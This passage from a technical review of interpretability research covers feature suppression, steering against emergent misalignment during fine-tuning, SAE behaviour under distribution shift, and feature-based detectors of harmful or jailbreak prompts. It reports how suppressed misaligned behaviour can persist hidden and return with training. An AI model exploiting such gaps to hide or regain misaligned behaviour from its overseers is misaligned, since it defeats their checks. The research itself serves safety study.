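Rerouting builds a new path to a behaviour, but a network can also keep the old path and stop it from reaching the output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in an autoencoder small enough to trace every contribution. Its features are 16 known inputs, not units of an SAE. An encoder compresses them into four hidden values, and a decoder reconstructs each input from those values. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions, so deleting B's direction would also delete A's.

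The researchers first trained the network to reconstruct all 16 features. They then penalised its output for B while keeping the encoder fixed. When B is present alone at strength m, that output is

ReLU(qm + b)

where q is the network's sensitivity to B and b is an adjustable number called the bias. Take q = 1 and m = 0.8. With a bias of 0, the output is 0.8. If training lowers the bias to −1, the sum is −0.2 and the ReLU turns it into zero. The network still computes a score that rises with B, but the score no longer gets past the ReLU.

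Samanta and colleagues used AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the output for B distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. After suppression, the average AUROC over 100 networks was 0.505. Restoring that one bias to its old value raised the average to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete, since the restored output detected only 35.5 per cent of the inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

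A stronger output is not enough to establish recovery. For example, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value turns −0.2 into 0.2. But A points the opposite way, so A alone at strength 0.8 gives −0.8 − 1 = −1.8, which becomes 1.8. The network's output for B would then be much stronger when only A was present. In the experiments, this change gave an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than chance.

The result was different when the encoder could also change during suppression. With the encoder and decoder learning at the same rate, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and a linear probe on the hidden values reached only 0.511. A more flexible classifier based on decision trees still reached 0.722, so the network hadn't deleted B completely, but adding a small amount of noise reduced this classifier to chance.

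Most of the erosion did not require a penalty on B. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs of networks in which B was already suppressed, the length of B's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B is statistically independent of the other features, so it doesn't help predict them. It does interfere with their reconstruction, and training removes that interference. In BLOCK-EM, the blocked features help with the training task, so training favours restoring their effects. Continued training can therefore erode a suppressed feature or rebuild its effects, depending on whether the feature helps with the remaining task.

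Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way. They recovered the ability through a deliberate edit using a saved value, whereas misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM through training alone. In both cases, a silent output or a penalty near zero is weak evidence that the underlying ability has gone.

### Pushing against a direction can strengthen it

Drake and Eberstadt describe a case in which an intervention during training made misalignment worse. They worked with a persona direction, a persona vector for misalignment in general, so their method doesn't need an SAE. While fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice, they subtracted a multiple of this direction from the model's activity. They give the following rates of misaligned answers over three training seeds:

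| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt interpret this as compensation. Suppose the training answers are most probable when the activity has a component of 3 along the persona direction. If the researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the weights have to produce a component of 5 for 3 to remain after the subtraction, and they still produce 5 when the subtraction ends.

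Preventative steering, a method from Chen and others, uses the same arithmetic in reverse. To reduce a trait, researchers add its persona direction during fine-tuning. If they add 3, the weights don't need to produce any of it, and the component returns to zero when researchers stop adding it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation, that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data.

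In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison across six domains, preventative steering reduced misalignment less than BLOCK-EM did for a similar loss of performance on the narrow task. The comparison covered only one epoch, so it doesn't show which method would hold up better over a longer run. One possible advantage of preventative steering is that it reduces the pressure to learn the trait, whereas BLOCK-EM opposes it.

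How much a direction matters also depends on the fine-tuning method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned after LoRA, but only 0.3 per cent were after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Full fine-tuning still taught the model to write insecure code, but apparently without relying on the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it strengthens a persona the model already has. BLOCK-EM used LoRA throughout, so its 20 features might matter less under full fine-tuning.

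### Deleting a direction throughout training

In projection, a third kind of intervention, researchers remove the component of the model's activations along a chosen direction at every training step, so it cannot reach later layers. Raising that component no longer lowers the loss, so gradient descent does not push the weights to raise it. After training, the researchers stop removing the component and test the model.

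Concept ablation fine-tuning, developed by Casademunt and others, removes directions during training that researchers have identified with interpretability tools. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. The tenfold reduction used directions from principal component analysis, so it supports intervening during training more than it supports using SAE features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also rates the method above early stopping for balancing safety and task performance, but notes that the interpretability work has to be repeated for each model.

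Drake and Eberstadt used projection to remove their persona direction, training with LoRA on insecure code. Of the coherent prose answers, 2.0 per cent were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when they removed a random direction instead. The model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code, at 8.0 per cent against 10.4. They conclude that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut to learning a task whose harm is hidden, such as insecure code, but can backfire when the harm is explicit, as in bad medical advice. However, they used projection for insecure code and subtraction for medical advice, so the difference may come from the operation rather than the data.

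A result on harmful advice suggests how training restores a blocked behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as cautious. The directions came from the difference in the model's activity and were similar across four unrelated subjects.

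Deleting the persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. The number of test prompts on which the model gave any misaligned answers fell from 58 of 83 to none. Deleting the same number of random directions left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5 per cent. In this experiment, training did not produce the misalignment in another way.

With this protection, the model's score for giving the bad advice in its training data also fell, from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf notes that this score comes from the same judgements of alignment as the main result, so a general improvement in the answers would lower it automatically. Even so, the model did not learn to give bad advice on one subject while behaving well on the rest. BLOCK-EM preserved the bad advice and the misalignment returned, while Nadaf's projection removed both, possibly because giving reckless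 advice is itself part of the disposition that the removed directions carry, and the model could not learn the training task without them.

Two further experiments show that the effect of an intervention depends on where and when it is made. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activity, misalignment was 26.6 per cent, almost the same as the 26.7 per cent without any filter. The filter stops certain weights from changing along those directions, but other changes can still move the activity along them. The two experiments also trained different weights, so they are not exactly comparable.

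Nadaf prevented all of the misalignment by deleting the directions during training. Deleting the same directions from the activity of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36 per cent of its misalignment. A direction may therefore be necessary for training to create a behaviour but carry only part of that behaviour afterwards, in which case ablating it in the finished model would underestimate its role in the behaviour's origin.

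## How features change when the inputs change

A feature can stop explaining a behaviour when the inputs change, even if the model and the SAE stay the same. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "sycophantic praise" after looking at product reviews, then uses it to study conversations about health. The model might represent flattery in those conversations along a direction that the dictionary covers poorly. The feature might fire on something its label doesn't describe, such as ordinary reassurance. Or the signal might be spread over more features, or different ones, so the named feature carries only a small part of it. These problems can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others.

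### When the model's main directions rotate

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation for poor coverage in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. An SAE learns its directions from one body of text. They argue that on different text, the model's activity concentrates in a rotated subspace (a flat slice of the full space, like a plane in three dimensions), and the SAE's directions no longer line up with it.

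To measure this, they collect activation vectors h on each kind of text and compute the matrix

M = average of h hᵀ

The top r eigenvectors of M are the r directions with the most activity, and they span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. Let Π_new be the matrix that projects a vector onto the active subspace for the new text. Let Π_dec do the same for the r directions that the dictionary's features emphasise most (the top singular vectors of W_dec). The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two matrices:

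Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖, where Δ² = 2 Σ sin² θ_i

and θ_1 to θ_r are the angles between the two subspaces.

Suppose that, in two dimensions with r = 1, the dictionary's main direction is (1, 0). On new text, the model's activity lies along (0.866, 0.5), 30 degrees away. A unit vector in the new direction has a component of 0.866 along the dictionary's direction, so the dictionary captures 0.866², or 75 per cent, of its squared length and loses sin²(30°), or 25 per cent. The gap is √(2 × 0.25), about 0.71, half the largest possible value.

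Lim and colleagues prove that the gap limits the extra loss, meaning the squared length lost by projecting onto the dictionary's subspace beyond what the best r-dimensional subspace would lose:

½(λ_r − λ_{r+1})Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ ½(λ_1 − λ_d)Δ²

Here λ_1 to λ_d are the eigenvalues of M for the new text, from largest to smallest. Suppose the activity in the example has strength 1 along the new direction and 0.2 at right angles to it. The best line loses 0.2. The dictionary's line loses 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the extra loss is 0.2. In two dimensions, both bounds exactly equal this extra loss.

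A second bound limits the distance between the old and new active subspaces to 2/γ times the size of the change in M, where γ is λ_r − λ_{r+1} for the original text. If γ is small, a slight change in the text can alter which directions count as the main ones. The bound applies to a dictionary only if its main directions match the active subspace of the text it learned from. In a small artificial network, large dictionaries met this condition. As Lim and colleagues rotated and rescaled the inputs, the gap and the reconstruction error grew together.

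### Coverage in real language models

The condition holds less well in language models. Lim and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B with SAEs and with transcoders, a related tool that reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output. The new text consisted of web pages from after the models' training, companies' financial filings, and prompts designed to induce false answers. With r = 64, their gaps correspond to the following shares of each active subspace that the dictionary's main subspace covers (in the 30-degree example, the share would be 75 per cent):

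| Text | GPT-2 transcoder | Pythia transcoder | GPT-2 SAE | Pythia SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the dictionary's training text | 73% | 53% | 26% | 23% |
| Recent web pages | 70% | 41% | 26% | 19% |
| Financial filings | 25% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Prompts inducing false answers | 22% | 15% | 6% | 5% |

The transcoder results fit the account well. The SAEs covered only about a quarter of the active subspace even on familiar text, so most of their gap existed before any shift. For example, the gap for Pythia's SAE was 9.95 on familiar text and 11.10 on financial filings, out of a maximum of 11.31. Coverage on the two least familiar kinds of text was about the same as the overlap between two random subspaces, which is 8 per cent in GPT-2 and 3 per cent in Pythia.

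The SAE may still be able to represent text that has low coverage by this measure. The GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so its features can together reach every direction, and the top 64 only summarise where they point. Replacing GPT-2's activity with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's loss by 0.0089 on financial filings and by 0.0185 on recent web pages, although coverage was far lower on the filings. Filings may be easier to predict, but the comparison suggests that the gap is a poor guide to how well an SAE works.

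The claim that shift rotates the subspace the model "uses" should also be treated with caution, because the active subspace contains the directions with the most activity, and later layers may depend on a direction with very little. Lim and colleagues make this point about their artificial network, where the main directions of activity do not necessarily determine the output.

### Features that fire outside their labels

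Feature labels can stop fitting on new inputs even when the dictionary reconstructs those inputs well. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on an image classifier. GPT-5.5 looked at the 25 familiar images that activated each feature most strongly and wrote a label for what they had in common. The test used 200 familiar images, 200 images of unfamiliar subjects and 200 with an unfamiliar appearance, such as corrupted photographs. For each image, GPT-5.5 judged whether the labels of the most strongly activated features fit. The labels fit familiar images more often than images in either unfamiliar set, and the difference was larger in later layers.

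The judge was told to reject only labels that clearly didn't describe the image, so the real mismatch may be worse. The mismatch probably arises because several descriptions fit the top examples equally well. If a feature responds to thin lines radiating from a point, and nearly all such lines in the training images belong to spider webs, the label "spider webs" will seem accurate on those images but will be wrong when the feature fires on a cracked windscreen. The use of TopK SAEs may also contribute, since some features have to fire for every image even if none of them suits it.

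This experiment used only images, but the "reasoning" features that fired on a complaint about a coffee machine are a similar case in language models.

### The same sentence in a new setting

Different features can fire even when the topic stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 1,000 short English prompts and altered each one in six ways, with 15 variants of each alteration. One prompt was about a woman called Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert. Mei and Ma used 27 SAEs from eight language models to record which features were active at the last token of a phrase that every variant of a prompt kept.

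| Alteration | Features shared with the original | Newly active features |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an unrelated sentence | 38% | 46% |
| Adding a competing task to ignore | 36% | 49% |
| Adding an instruction such as to restate the request | 39% | 45% |
| Adding formatting, such as the label "Prompt:" | 38% | 50% |
| Adding punctuation | 69% | 20% |
| Replacing a word, such as Maya with Olivia | 78% | 13% |

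The middle column shows the features active in both versions as a percentage of those active in either. The last column shows the percentage of the altered prompt's active features that were inactive in the original. If each version has 60 active features, an overlap of 38 per cent means that they share about 33 and the other 27 in each are different. Adding a label that doesn't change the request therefore changed far more features than replacing the person in the sentence.

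The changes were systematic. Added context and formatting produced larger recurring changes than small edits in all 27 SAEs and, on average across SAEs, for all 1,000 prompts. Mei and Ma also selected features whose activation moved consistently in one direction under a given alteration. On new variants, these features moved in the expected direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for random features from the same pool of candidates. When they held out one whole way of making an alteration, the figure for the held-out variants was still 89 per cent. Lost activation made up 59 to 77 per cent of the change in the selected features, depending on the alteration.

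Much of this probably reflects a real change in the model's activity. When Mei and Ma stopped the model from attending to the added context, the response to that context in the Pythia SAEs fell to less than a tenth of its size. Attention had carried information from the added text to the measured token, and a good dictionary should represent that information.

Mei and Ma didn't test labels, but their results matter for any label based on top examples, because those examples show only the settings in which the feature fired most strongly. If a feature fires on a sentence about jazz alone but not after the word "Prompt:", then "jazz" leaves out part of what controls it, and a reading of zero is weak evidence that jazz is absent. The problem may be smaller for strong features than these percentages suggest, because a barely active feature counts as much as a very active one. Researchers could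 check this by placing the top passages in several different settings and measuring whether the feature still fires.

### Why typos activate more features

Unfamiliar input can also raise the number of active features. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on simple stories that should contain no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text divided into tokens. They then introduced typos, such as two swapped letters, without changing the length of any word. The number of different features that fired over a passage rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30 per cent higher when every word had a typo.

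Suresh and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 5 per cent of words cut its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions seen in training, typos in 75 per cent of words cut accuracy from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent, while the number of active features rose by about 10 per cent. Part of that rise may be because Llama often splits a misspelt word into more tokens, so more features can fire.

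Calling the extra features "spurious concepts" goes further than the evidence. Nobody checked what they represented, and some could correctly indicate that a word was misspelt or that the text was ambiguous. Accuracy was lower when the extra features appeared, but nobody removed them to see whether it recovered.

To measure how unfamiliar an input is to the model, Suresh and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with the activity of unusual features:

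F = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here, s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i fires. With natural logarithms, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 13.8 to the score if it fires on one training example in 1,000, but only 4.4 if it fires on one in ten. The average score was 527.9 for ordinary stories, 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half their words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

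The score doesn't depend on any feature having a good label. SAEs trained from three other random seeds gave nearly identical results, even though individual features differ between seeds. However, the method requires an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty, because the number of active features at a token can't rise in a TopK SAE.

### Realigning the dictionary without retraining

Lim and colleagues propose correcting poor coverage by adjusting the dictionary instead of training a new one. Fitting the adjustment takes about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors from the new text. The method changes the feature directions but not the encoder, so every feature fires exactly as before. It first rotates the directions into the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that moves them least. In the 30-degree example, (1, 0) becomes (0.866, 0.5) and the 25 per cent loss disappears. An optional second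 step refits the directions so that the existing feature activations reconstruct the new vectors better, with penalties for leaving the subspace or moving far from the rotated directions.

To score a dictionary, they run the model on its reconstruction and remove the 32 top-ranked features. The score is the resulting fall in the target token's logit, divided by the change from removing every feature. These are the results for GPT-2's SAE:

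| Dictionary | Recent web pages | Financial filings | Prompts inducing false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.796 | 0.667 | 1.134 |
| Fine-tuned on the new text | 0.802 | 0.687 | 1.155 |
| Retrained from scratch on the new text | 0.856 | 0.797 | 1.276 |
| Trained on text the model wrote | 0.760 | 0.683 | 1.082 |
| Realigned | 0.871 | 0.809 | 1.303 |

Realigning did slightly better than retraining and took half a second instead of about 39 minutes, excluding the search for good settings. It also improved reconstruction on all three kinds of text. All the results used a single random seed, so the small lead over retraining may not be reliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, realigning raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

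A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. A score above 1 means that removing the top features lowers the token's logit more than removing all of them, so the remaining features lowered the logit on balance. The score is also computed by running the model on a reconstruction, so it measures how strongly the realigned features affect the output there, but not whether the intact model relies on them.

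Other results weaken the link between the gap and the improvement. In a GPT-2 transcoder, rotation alone reduced the gap on the false-answer prompts from 7.63 to zero, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting widened the gap again to 1.59 and raised the score to 0.96. The rotation had squeezed all 24,576 feature directions into 32 dimensions, which may have removed much of the difference between them. Realigning also raised the score of Pythia's SAE by 0.07 on new samples of familiar text, so some of the benefit evidently doesn't come from correcting for distribution shift. The gains on unfamiliar text were larger, at 0.14 to 0.46.

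### Is a realigned feature the same feature?

Realigning a feature changes its direction but preserves its activation. The same passages would activate it, so a label based on its top passages would stay the same. The feature's effect on the output could still change, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. In the 30-degree example, steering by 4 adds (4, 0) along the original direction and (3.46, 2) along the realigned one. The difference between these two vectors is about half as long as either one.

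In one case, realigning the feature directions reversed the explanation. On a prompt where GPT-2 should predict "American", Lim and colleagues compared how much three transcoder features contributed to nationality words and to unrelated words. With the original directions, the features contributed 0.55 more to the unrelated words. With the realigned directions and identical activations, they contributed 1.39 more to the nationality words. But the researchers had chosen the three features for their effect after realignment, so the example was likely to favour the new directions.

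A fairer test used features chosen with the original dictionary on familiar text, three each for nationalities, first names and professions. On new prompts, 93 to 96 per cent of their contributions kept the same sign after realignment, and contributions before and after realignment had correlations of 0.86 to 0.93. By this standard, they are mostly the same features. The 4 to 7 per cent of contributions that changed sign still matter when explaining a single output, because the feature switched between supporting a word and opposing it.

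Whether the feature counts as the same therefore depends on the claim being made about it. Realignment does not change whether the feature fires on the new text when the model flatters. But the claim that the feature causes the model to flatter needs a new experiment, because the direction that the researcher would ablate or steer along has moved. A researcher could ablate along the old and new directions on the new text, with the reconstruction error added back, to learn which better describes the model.

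Realigning doesn't change how any feature fires, so it can't correct a feature that fires on inputs its label doesn't cover, or restore one that stops firing after someone adds "Prompt:" to the text.

### Training the SAE on other data

Training an SAE on new data can change the directions of its features and when they fire. It can also add features, such as the refusal features that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack.

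Lim and colleagues found that retraining on specialised data can also do harm. Retraining GPT-2's SAE on recent web pages improved its score, but its reconstructions then changed the model's loss by 0.0375, twice as much as before. When a GPT-2 transcoder was retrained on the false-answer prompts, its score fell from 0.737 to 0.528, and the change in loss grew from 0.047 to 0.276. Lim and colleagues note that retraining on new data can distort what a dictionary had already learned. Fine-tuning the existing SAE, by contrast, improved GPT-2's reconstructions on all three kinds of text but barely raised the scores.

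A retrained dictionary also needs new labels, and its features may not correspond to the old ones. One alternative is to keep the original dictionary and add features by training a second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct in the new domain. In Lim and colleagues' tests, this method ranked second, behind realigning, for GPT-2's transcoder, but it lowered the SAE's score on two of the three kinds of text.

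Training on a broad mixture from the start would avoid changing dictionaries later, though Lim and colleagues didn't test this. But rare material would probably get few features. If a large general collection contained only a little medical text, representing that text would do little to reduce the total reconstruction error.

### Unusual features as a warning

Researchers who can't repair an explanation may still be able to tell when to distrust it. Suresh and colleagues' SAE-based score separated ordinary stories from stories with typos in 80 per cent of words almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. With typos in 20 per cent of words, the AUROC was 0.815. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far activity lies from its usual range, reached 0.982 and 0.762 respectively without an SAE, so the SAE's advantage was modest.

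Karmacharya and colleagues use the pattern of active features instead of their number, so their method works with TopK SAEs. They compare an image's feature activations with the average for the class that the model predicts, and treat low similarity as a warning that the subject may be unfamiliar. In tests on unfamiliar subjects, the method had an average AUROC of 0.924 for a transformer-based classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. For an older type of network, the lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893.

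Both methods work best on inputs that are obviously different. Karmacharya and colleagues' transformer detector, with a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, accepted 3.5 per cent of handwritten digits but 83.8 per cent of images from a test set designed to resemble the familiar classes. Inputs that resemble familiar ones may be the most dangerous for an explanation, because nothing about them prompts a researcher to check the feature's label. A warning also doesn't show which feature has become unreliable, or whether any has. For example, a misspelt request for flattery might be flagged as unusual even though the flattery feature is working normally.

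Suresh and colleagues went further and trained the model to produce more typical feature patterns. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its features on successful jailbreaks resembled those on unsuccessful ones, and the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 46 to 7 per cent, with almost no loss on MMLU. The same approach raised question-answering accuracy on error-filled speech transcripts from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent. Accuracy rose by nearly as much on clean text, from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent, which means that much of the gain on transcripts may not come from correcting unfamiliar activity. This kind of training also makes unusual feature patterns less useful as a warning, because the model may then produce typical patterns even when the input is unusual.

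## Whether feature-based classifiers work on new kinds of input

Researchers can measure how much these changes matter by building a classifier from features. They train it to recognise, say, harmful requests in one kind of text, then test it on another kind. If the features stop firing on the new text, or fire for other reasons, the classifier makes more mistakes.

Researchers had good reason to expect feature-based classifiers to work well on new kinds of input. If a feature is the concept the model uses, a classifier built on it should work wherever the model uses that concept. A classifier trained on raw activations, by contrast, can rely on any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones.

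### Linear probes and k-sparse probes

A linear probe on raw activity h estimates the probability that an example belongs to a class as

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is the sigmoid and w contains thousands of trained weights. A k-sparse probe uses only k features of an SAE. The usual way to choose them is by activation difference, keeping the k features for which it is largest in either direction. Training then fits the same kind of formula to those k activations. With k = 1, the classifier is a single feature with a threshold.

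Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for a question mark, and the dictionary has a feature for each. In the training data, every harmful request is an instruction, (1, 0), and every harmless one is a question, (0, 1). A linear probe trained on these examples gives the two numbers equal and opposite weights, so it classifies a request as harmful if the first number is larger. It therefore misses a harmful question with the vector (0.9, 1). A 1-sparse probe that uses only the harmfulness feature, with a threshold of 0.5, classifies it correctly.

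The activation difference is equally large for the harmfulness feature and the question-mark feature, so the selection method does not favour either one. A 1-sparse probe on the question-mark feature would classify all the training data correctly but misclassify every harmful question.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that one of the best features for separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such formatting differences before their main tests, which also helped the linear probes.

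### Harmful requests in new forms

Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 examples, with harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful text into innocuous prompts, for example by asking only how many words it contained. For the test on new inputs, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and innocuous requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

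The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Feature-based probes could hardly have beaten a linear probe this good, but they also failed to match it.

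The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activity, which draws on every feature. On familiar test prompts, it scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activity, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. Choosing too few features, or the wrong ones, was therefore not the only problem, and some of the signal that carries over to new prompts was probably in the reconstruction error. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and similar findings from other groups.

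### Questions the model can't answer

Linear probes are not always so reliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in Gemma 2's activations that a question was answerable. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, which pairs short passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer, to find the most predictive of an SAE's 131,000 features. On other SQuAD questions, the best single features were right about 80 per cent of the time and the linear probe about 90 per cent.

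They then tested the same classifiers on four other kinds of question. On a SQuAD-style dataset, a few of the top features matched the linear probe. On equations that sometimes contained an undefined variable, several features and the linear probe all did well. On questions about the age of a person who might or might not be famous, some features did fairly well but the linear probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Combining features raised accuracy on the SQuAD-style dataset, but on the others it did no better than the best single feature.

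These results come from layer 31. At layer 20, the features selected on SQuAD generally transferred less well. Heindrich and colleagues also searched the layer 20 dictionary with examples from the equation, celebrity and yes-or-no datasets, and found good features for each. They conclude that the standard search can miss good features that the dictionary contains. But a search with labels from the celebrity dataset may simply find a feature for famous names, which would separate that dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions well without representing answerability.

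### Scarce, mislabelled and shifted data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with other classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. The paper used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features. The alternatives included logistic regression, which is the standard way to train a linear probe, and four other methods, such as small neural networks.

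Researchers normally pick the method that does best on validation data, a sample kept back from training. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final test score. Picking a method this way doesn't work if the validation data has wrong labels or differs from the test data, so in those conditions they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

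| Condition | What they varied | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing | Adding them slightly lowered the score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Adding them didn't help |
| Imbalanced data | 5 to 95% positive examples | Adding them didn't help |
| Mislabelled data | 0 to 50% of labels wrong | Worse than logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | New kinds of test input in 8 tasks | Worse than logistic regression |

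Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. Three of the eight tasks changed the language of the text, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. The other two used deliberately extreme tests of grammar and logical entailment.

The most favourable result for SAEs came from mislabelled data. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset contained errors.

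### Crossing languages

One covariate-shift task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French. The feature depended heavily on the English wording, although its label described a concept.

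Features for toxic language carry over better. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested them on Gemma 2 models in five languages. They added up each feature's activation over the whole text, recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on the complete list rather than on a few selected features.

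They measured performance by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall R (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Classifiers using all the features scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a linear probe on raw activations. Classifiers using small sets of features chosen by activation difference scored 0.75 to 0.80. Classifiers trained on English also worked in other languages, but their F1 was 15 to 20 per cent lower than that of classifiers trained on the target language.

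The evidence that features transfer better than raw activations is weaker than it appears from the main scores. Across languages and layers, classifiers using the full list of features reached the highest scores, but their scores also varied the most. Classifiers using raw activations were competitive and more stable. Gallifant and colleagues also report that small sets of features had a higher average score than the full list in this comparison.

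Alibaba's Qwen Team repeated the toxicity test in 13 languages on two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, using a classifier that needs no trained weights (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). The team scored each feature by the share of toxic texts on which it fired minus the share of clean texts on which it fired. They kept the few highest-scoring features and classified a text as toxic if any of them fired anywhere in it. In English, the best layer of each model gave an F1 above 0.90. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the classifier kept about 99 per cent of its performance, averaged over the languages.

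Features chosen in English worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. Half of the test texts were toxic, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 somewhat above 0.67 in a language distant from English is a modest success. The results show that some toxicity features work across languages, but not that they do so better than raw activity, because the team didn't compare their transfer with a linear probe's.

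### Sketches, paintings and difficult photographs

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report better generalisation for images. They trained SAEs on the final layer of three image models, using the ImageNet collection of photographs. They then trained one linear classifier on each model's raw output and another on all the SAE features. The tests kept ImageNet's categories but changed the kind of picture. These are the percentages of correct answers:

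| Test images | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, SAE | CLIP, raw | CLIP, SAE | ResNet, raw | ResNet, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

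The best evidence for better transfer is that the SAE raised DINOv2's accuracy by 3.6 points on difficult photographs and 1.2 on sketches, compared with 0.6 on familiar photographs. However, it lowered DINOv2's accuracy on artistic images by 8.8 points, a loss larger than any of its gains. CLIP gained about as much on new photographs as on familiar ones, which reflects a better classifier overall rather than better transfer. The SAE made ResNet worse on every test.

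The SAE features outnumber the raw values by eight to one, but this probably doesn't explain the gains, because an SAE trained without the sparsity penalty gave results similar to raw activity. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The SAEs were trained on ImageNet itself, which may have made its categories easier to separate, and Olson and colleagues say that more tuning might improve the classifiers on raw activity.

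### Whether better SAEs close the gap

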